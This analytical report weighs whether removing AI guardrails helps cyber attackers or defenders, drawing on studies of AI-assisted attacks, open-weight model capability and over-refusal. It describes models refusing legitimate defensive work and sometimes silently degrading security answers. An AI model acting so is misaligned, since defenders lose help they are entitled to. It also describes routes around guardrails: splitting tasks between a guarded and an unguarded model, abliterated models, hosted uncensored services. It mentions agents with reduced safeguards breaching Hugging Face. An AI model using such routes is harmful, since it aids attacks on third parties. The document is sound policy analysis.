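Talos found that results depended largely on the operator's skill, while Anthropic found that skill only weakly predicted risk. Both can be right because they measured different outcomes. Talos looked at whether people's projects worked. Anthropic scored potential as well as actual damage, so a novice who used Claude to write ransomware could score highly even if the ransomware later failed on a victim's network.

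The number of techniques people used has the same limitation, because it doesn't show how many worked. The least skilled attackers in Anthropic's study used about 16 distinct techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, according to GovTech Review's *Anthropic study reports on AI use in cyber attacks*. AI evidently lets unskilled people attempt a wide range of techniques.

The populations differ too. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro you've got this* draws on logs that attackers left exposed, and its analysts judged the attackers' skill from the same logs that showed their results. An attacker whose code failed may have looked less skilled than one who had better luck, so the link between skill and success would be exaggerated.

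Anthropic may instead have weakened the measured link between skill and risk by analysing only banned accounts with enough detail to assess. Suppose, with invented figures, that it banned 300 skilled users, 200 of them high-risk, and 700 unskilled users, 100 of them high-risk. The correlation is then 0.52. If investigators document every account that is skilled or high-risk, but only 100 of the 600 that are neither, the correlation among documented accounts falls to 0.17. Anthropic hasn't published enough to show whether this happened, but the weak correlation it found doesn't establish that skill has stopped mattering.

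Anthropic's conclusion is probably closer to the truth for routine attacks with a capable agent. Talos's conclusion fits custom projects better, since those require people to maintain software and recognise faults.

### Whom removing guardrails would help more

The comparison so far concerns the benefit of having AI. Removing guardrails could favour a different group. If removal doesn't damage the model, its effect on each group is given by the earlier formula, r(a − b), with that group's own values. Novices may meet more refusals, but they may be less able to use the answers. These invented figures show how the balance can change.

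| Task and tool | Person | Refusal rate (r) | Success if the model helps (a) | Success with the alternative (b) | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple task, chatbot | Novice | 60% | 40% | 10% | +18 points |
| Simple task, chatbot | Expert | 20% | 90% | 80% | +2 points |
| Hard exploit, chatbot | Novice | 90% | 3% | 0% | +3 points |
| Hard exploit, chatbot | Expert | 90% | 50% | 20% | +27 points |
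| Hard exploit, capable agent | Novice | 90% | 60% | 0% | +54 points |
| Hard exploit, capable agent | Expert | 90% | 70% | 20% | +45 points |

The university contest provides the best evidence that refusals hinder novices. People with little AI experience made up roughly half of the participants, but 91 per cent of the errors caused by guardrails occurred in their conversations. One of them had asked outright for a target's social security number. The researchers report that agents did not have the same problems, which suggests that many refusals resulted from how people phrased their requests.

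But the researchers grouped people by experience with AI, not by hacking skill, and they counted refusals without measuring how many challenges people failed to solve because of them. Some of the refused requests might not have helped even if an unguarded model had answered them.

Guardrails also seem to block work that mainly experts request. Anthropic's filters block exploit development, and few of the people in RAND's trial got far enough to need help with the hardest steps. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* reports that guardrails increasingly block legitimate defensive work. In July 2026, for example, a model refused to analyse forensic data during a breach at Hugging Face. Experts therefore can't always get a model to comply, though a defender in the middle of an incident may have less time than an attacker to get round a refusal.

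Removing guardrails could also make little difference to either group. Axios reports that attackers of all skill levels in Talos's logs mostly used closed models and got past their guardrails easily. If r is already low for everyone, nobody gains much. But the logs probably underrepresent people who gave up after a refusal, and those people may well be novices.

None of these studies gave novices and experts both a guarded and an unguarded version of the same model, so there is no direct test of whom removing guardrails helps more. With a chatbot, that probably depends on the task, as in the table. With a capable agent, removal seems likely to help novices more, because the agent brings their chance of success close to an expert's, while experts have more alternatives if a guarded agent refuses. That advantage disappears if novices can't get the unguarded agent running, or if another agent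 will do the same work without refusing.

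## Other models attackers can use, and what guardrails cost defenders

An attacker whose request is refused can try another model, as the operator who attacked Telegram applications did. Removing one model's guardrails therefore helps attackers only as far as that model is better than the best one they could already use. Models also refuse defenders' requests, and how much this hinders defenders also depends on which other models they can use.

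### The best alternative

Suppose a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence, always refuses to help with a particular task. Suppose also that a novice succeeds at the task 20 per cent of the time with only the internet, 35 per cent with an unguarded open-weight model, and 44 per cent with the frontier model once its guardrails are removed. The unguarded frontier model raises the novice's success rate by 24 percentage points over the internet alone. But the novice could already reach 35 per cent with the open-weight model, so removing the frontier model's guardrails adds only 9 points.

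In the earlier formula, r(a − b) − d, the open-weight model has raised b from 20 to 35 per cent. The figures below, also invented, show how removing guardrails has less effect as b rises.

| What the novice uses after a refusal | Success rate | Gain from removal |
|---|---|---|
| The internet only | 20% | +24 points |
| An older closed model that will help | 28% | +16 points |
| An unguarded open-weight model | 35% | +9 points |
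| An unguarded open-weight model and the guarded frontier model together | 40% | +4 points |

The last row is possible because an attacker can split the work between two models. The guarded model will still explain error messages and write ordinary scripts, so the attacker needs the weaker model only for the steps the guarded one refuses.

All this assumes that novices can get the open-weight model running. If only half can, and the rest use the internet instead, the average success rate across all novices is 27.5 per cent. Removing the guardrails from a frontier model that everyone can use then adds 16.5 percentage points on average, with most of the gain going to the novices who couldn't run the open-weight model.

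### How far behind open-weight models are

AISI estimated in July 2026 that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 (from the Chinese company Z.ai) and DeepSeek V4-Pro, trailed the best closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. On The Last Ones, the simulated corporate attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a frontier model even at release. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. AISI also made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

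Open-weight models were cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 71 times for the price of one Opus run. Ziegler, a practitioner quoted in a CyberScoop article on tests by the security company XBOW, thinks cheap models can overtake frontier ones when people give them more time. But more attempts won't get a model past a step it can't do at all.

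A lag in months also doesn't show how much ability an attacker gives up, because the same five-month lag can mean a large gap in ability if frontier models suddenly improve. AISI saw such a jump in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will follow. In CAISI's joint test with AISI that summer, Kimi K3 raised the top open-weight score on an exploit benchmark to 32 per cent, from GLM-5.2's 24 per cent, but the best American models were still far ahead.

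Results from the autumn are mixed on how close Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, comes to leading US models. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by Irregular, an AI security company. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment. But when Anthropic measured how often models could develop working attacks on software flaws, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 12 per cent of attempts and Mythos in 14 per cent. NIST puts GLM-5.3 about four months behind leading US systems.

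Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, compared an open-weight DeepSeek model with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which only approved users could get. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which draws on Wired's coverage, reports that the OpenAI model completed about 81 per cent of the objectives in two simulated company networks, and the DeepSeek model 73 per cent. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model.

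For an attacker who can run DeepSeek, access to the restricted model would therefore add about 8 points, not 81. The difference was larger in the harder scenario, where the agent had to break into one company and use it to reach another. There, the OpenAI model met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek met 21, a gap of 19 points. These scores count partial progress, and an attacker who meets only 21 of the objectives may have nothing to sell.

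Open-weight models come closest to closed models on short, self-contained tasks. For a November test, the Israeli firm A Security planted flaws in purpose-built web applications. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of them in every run, more than any of five closed models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) tested models on software flaws with no published solutions, so no model could have memorised the answers. The open-weight GLM-5.3 averaged 0.59 out of 1 for its attacks, and Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.60.

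Removing a frontier model's guardrails would therefore give little extra help to someone who can already run one of these models and wants to find ordinary web flaws. It would probably help much more with a long attack through several networks. Open-weight agents also still fail on live targets. Punto Informatico's *Agente AI con DeepSeek usato per colpire server vulnerabili* describes a criminal's DeepSeek agent that found 84 possible servers, failed to break into the one it chose, switched to a different program and failed again.

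### What the lag gives defenders

The lag gives defenders some time to use a frontier model to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers have an unguarded equivalent. This works only as long as guardrails and access limits keep attackers from using the frontier model itself. Without these protections, attackers would have the same abilities on the day of release.

There is some evidence that defenders make use of early access to a model. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected companies Mythos Preview in April 2026, months before any comparable open-weight model. A post reproduced by Mediafax summarises a study of 13 large American companies in the project. They disclosed about 120 per cent more flaws than expected from a comparison group of 267 Chinese technology firms, or roughly 36 extra per company each month. But Anthropic chose the companies, and the gain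 was only about 40 per cent when they were compared with 26 large firms outside China.

Using the lower estimate and starting from 29 flaws a month, the 13 companies would disclose about 150 extra flaws a month, or 600 to 1,100 over a lag of four to seven months. Taking that many flaws away from attackers would help defenders, though nobody knows how many remain.

After defenders find a flaw, they have to repair it. Heldt and colleagues found that models scored higher on repairs than on attacks in two of their five software environments, and lower in the other three. Even when a repair or other defensive change had stopped the original exploit, another exploit worked in 92 of 524 checks, about 18 per cent (the checks were not independent of one another). After a company issues a good repair, its customers still have to install it. If finding and repairing a flaw takes two months and customers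 take another four to install the repair, a five-month lag is too short.

Peter Haigh of the NCSC expects open-weight models with Astra's level of cyber ability during 2027, according to Help Net Security. He advises organisations to review any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier, to patch flaws within hours and to take equipment they can't patch or monitor off the internet. Organisations can do much of this without AI. The owners of the FortiGate firewalls could have changed their weak passwords at any time, and a longer lag would not have protected those who didn't.

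### Getting hold of an unguarded model

Hugging Face, the website where developers publish most open models, listed more than 6,000 models in spring 2026 that had been altered by one popular method to stop them refusing requests, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). Removing refusals used to take an experienced specialist, but automated tools can now do it in minutes, and the head of one AI security company says a $400 laptop is enough.

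That laptop can run only a small model, though. A compressed model typically needs about half a byte of memory per parameter, so one with 9 billion parameters takes up 4.5 gigabytes and fits easily. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with 552 billion, would need about 276 gigabytes. An attacker who wants a model that capable has to rent powerful machines, which takes money and some technical knowledge. The count of 6,000 is therefore weak evidence of how many people can run a model good enough for a serious attack.

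Hosted services remove most of this difficulty. According to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, one of them offers an altered GLM-5.3 through a web browser and has not yet introduced robust identity checks. Its co-founder argues that defenders need to reproduce what attackers do. A novice needs no more skill to use the service than to use any other chatbot, but the operator can keep records and close accounts. The alteration may not matter for some attacks, since the original GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks in Irregular's tests.

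Someone looking for an unguarded model may also become a victim of malware. Gigazine's *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告* reports that a researcher scanned more than three million repositories and found malware in five models advertised as uncensored. Two came from one publisher, who uploaded them in mid-November 2026 and later issued an update that made the hidden program run. The program could steal saved passwords, record keystrokes and use the victim's machine to mine cryptocurrency. Five is a tiny fraction of the models available, so this risk alone won't keep many people away. But the risk is probably greater for novices, who are less likely than experts to know to run an unfamiliar file on an isolated machine.

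In September 2026, RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* observed that most documented criminal use of AI had so far involved closed models. This is surprising if free, unguarded models are easy to get. Closed models may be good enough, and easy enough to mislead, that few criminals bother to switch. Setting up an open-weight model may also put people off, or developers' records may be missing attacks that used other models. The ARTEX attacks, which mostly ran on DeepSeek, became public after RUSI's article and suggest that attackers have begun to shift toward open-weight models.

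### Chinese developers' limits

Most of the strongest open-weight models come from China, and their developers have become more cautious. Ding and Anderson reported in Bloomberg in November 2026 that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have reduced offensive ability, and that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro lost part of its hacking training. Alibaba also withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model, so people cannot download the full version and alter it.

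Government pressure is one likely reason. In October, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. The draft could also restrict overseas use of "world-leading" language models. Charles Li, TeamT5's chief analyst, thinks Beijing increasingly sees these abilities as strategic assets. If so, it may want to keep them for its own use, and the limits would not stop state-backed Chinese groups from using them.

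The limits can't affect copies already downloaded, but they could stop open-weight models from improving, which would make the guardrails on closed models more important. Suppose the best unguarded open-weight model stays at 35 per cent in the first example while the unguarded frontier model improves from 44 to 60. The effect of removing the frontier model's guardrails then rises from 9 points to 25. AISI's estimate of the lag comes from a period when Chinese companies released their best weights freely, so a forecast based on it may be too pessimistic if those companies stay cautious and no other developer releases comparable models.

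### Refusals of defensive work

Defenders study malware, test for weaknesses and trace how intruders got in, so their requests often look like an attacker's. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) examined 2,390 requests from an American competition in which student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. Every request came from a defender with permission to do the work. The models refused 291 of them, or 12.2 per cent.

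| Model | Share of requests refused |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 6.6% |

The refusal rate varied by task. The models refused 43.8 per cent of requests to harden a system (make it more secure), 34.3 per cent of requests to analyse malware, and no requests to read through logs.

Requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5 per cent of the time, and other requests 11.2 per cent. But these words can't explain most of the refusals. The overall refusal rate was 12.2 per cent, which implies that only about one request in 20 contained such a word and that those requests made up about an eighth of all refusals. The researchers also found that a request's overall meaning predicted refusal much better than its vocabulary did.

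The models refused 21.8 per cent of requests from students who explained that they were defenders, compared with 11.6 per cent from other students. Differences in what the students asked for could explain part of that gap, so the researchers rewrote the refused requests without the explanation. On the same set of tasks, the refusal rate fell to 13.7 per cent. Attackers often claim to have permission, and training may have made the models more likely to refuse anyone who does.

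The study counts vague answers as refusals. It also looks only at single exchanges, so it doesn't show how many students got help by asking again. The models date from 2024, and some newer ones have different rules about what to refuse, as Fable 5.1 does for searches of source code. The 12.2 per cent figure is good evidence that guardrails block defenders by mistake, but a poor estimate of how often they do so now.

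Guardrails can hinder defenders, as in the July 2026 breach at Hugging Face. The intruders were OpenAI agents running with reduced safeguards in an internal test. Hugging Face's main cloud-based model refused to analyse the forensic data, which delayed the response, according to Cisco Talos. The company then used GLM-5.2, Punto Informatico reports.

As with attackers, refusals lower the success rate of a defender in this position by r(a − b), where b is the success rate with whatever they use instead. A good open-weight model raises b for both sides, so guardrails hinder both attackers and defenders less. Hugging Face could switch models quickly because working with open models is its business. A hospital would probably find it much harder to set up an open model during an attack, and its rules might forbid a Chinese one.

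Talos recommends preparing for refusals by measuring how often a model refuses and sending refused requests to an unrestricted model on the organisation's own machines. This works only if someone notices the refusal. Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini, in *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, complain that some frontier models do worse at security work without notice or explanation. They prefer an outright block, because a defender who gets a weak answer may conclude that there was nothing to find.

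### Access for verified defenders

Developers have tried checking who their users are, so that they can help defenders without helping attackers. OpenAI offers its Daybreak models for general defensive work and a more specialised tier, Daybreak Red, for people authorised to test systems by attacking them. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* reports that the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber writes working exploits better than the general GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of these users therefore get a more capable model as well as fewer refusals. Anthropic has Project Glasswing, which began with about 50 organisations, and a verification programme for security professionals.

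These programmes address the problem the competition revealed. A model can't distinguish real defenders from people who falsely claim to be defenders, but a company can check a person's employer, contract or professional record before granting access. The check doesn't depend on how the person words a request, so it should also help agents, which may not be able to rephrase a refused request.

But verification takes time. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack* points out that only a few hundred approved organisations can use the most capable American models, and that nobody can know in advance who will need them next. Small organisations are likely to be left out, although they often have the weakest defences. They still get some of the benefit, because a large software company's fixes also protect its customers.

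Defenders can also lose access to a model. *The Attack, the Defender and the Same AI Capability*, by fdaudens, recounts that in June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company temporarily suspended both models for everyone. A security team that relied on Mythos would have lost access without doing anything wrong. Verified accounts also give criminals a new target, because a stolen account with looser guardrails is worth more than an ordinary one.

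Approved access also doesn't guarantee better results. In tests by Heldt and colleagues, OpenAI's service for defenders, Daybreak Blue, averaged 0.20 for repairs, compared with 0.23 for the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol. With ten comparisons each, that difference means little, but the tests showed no sign of a large benefit.

### Whether to keep or relax guardrails

In June 2026, Uren's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argued that limits on closed models no longer matter much because freely available models have nearly caught up, so guardrails inconvenience defenders while attackers download another model. This is a reasonable argument for tasks that open-weight models do well, but it was premature for long attacks. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at the time, completed none of the attacks in a set of long scenarios in Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security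 Benchmarks*. It usually managed the reconnaissance or an early break-in and then failed.

Assessing one model at a time can also understate the combined effect of removing guardrails. Suppose two companies have equally good guarded models, and an open-weight alternative gets novices to 35 per cent. If the first company removes its guardrails, novices who can run the alternative go from 35 to 44 per cent. The second company can then remove its own and truthfully claim that this adds nothing. Each company can cite the other's model to justify going first, even though the two removals together add 9 percentage points. A developer that uses the alternatives to justify removal should therefore count only models that are already available without guardrails.

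People who want looser guardrails can reply that better help also benefits defenders, who far outnumber attackers. Linder and colleagues accept a version of this argument. They argue that defensive value adds up over many ordinary users, while a small number of highly capable attackers do much of the harm. Those attackers are also best able to manage without a particular model. But agents may weaken this argument, because they could allow many less capable people to do serious harm.

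Linder and colleagues propose that developers weigh five things for each kind of request: how much of an attack the answer would perform, how much harm could follow, how much expertise the answer contains, how much it would help a defender, and how often legitimate users ask for it. By that standard, refusing almost half of requests to harden a system makes little sense, because hardening clearly helps defenders and they do it all the time. Refusal makes far more sense when the request is for an agent that finds strangers' servers and attacks them.

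Exploit writing falls in between, and checking what other models can do could help a developer decide whether its own model should refuse. If open-weight models can already write a certain kind of exploit, refusing to write it does little to stop anyone who can run those models, and it slows down defenders who need to test their own systems. If only frontier models can write it, refusing keeps it from almost everyone outside the approved programmes. The developer would have to repeat this check every few months.

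Relaxing a guardrail because an open-weight model can do the same task would still help some attackers. In the example where half of novices can't get such a model running, that half would go from 20 to 44 per cent, while the other half would gain 9 points. If hosted services made open-weight models easy to use, the first group would be smaller and the case for keeping the guardrail would be weaker.
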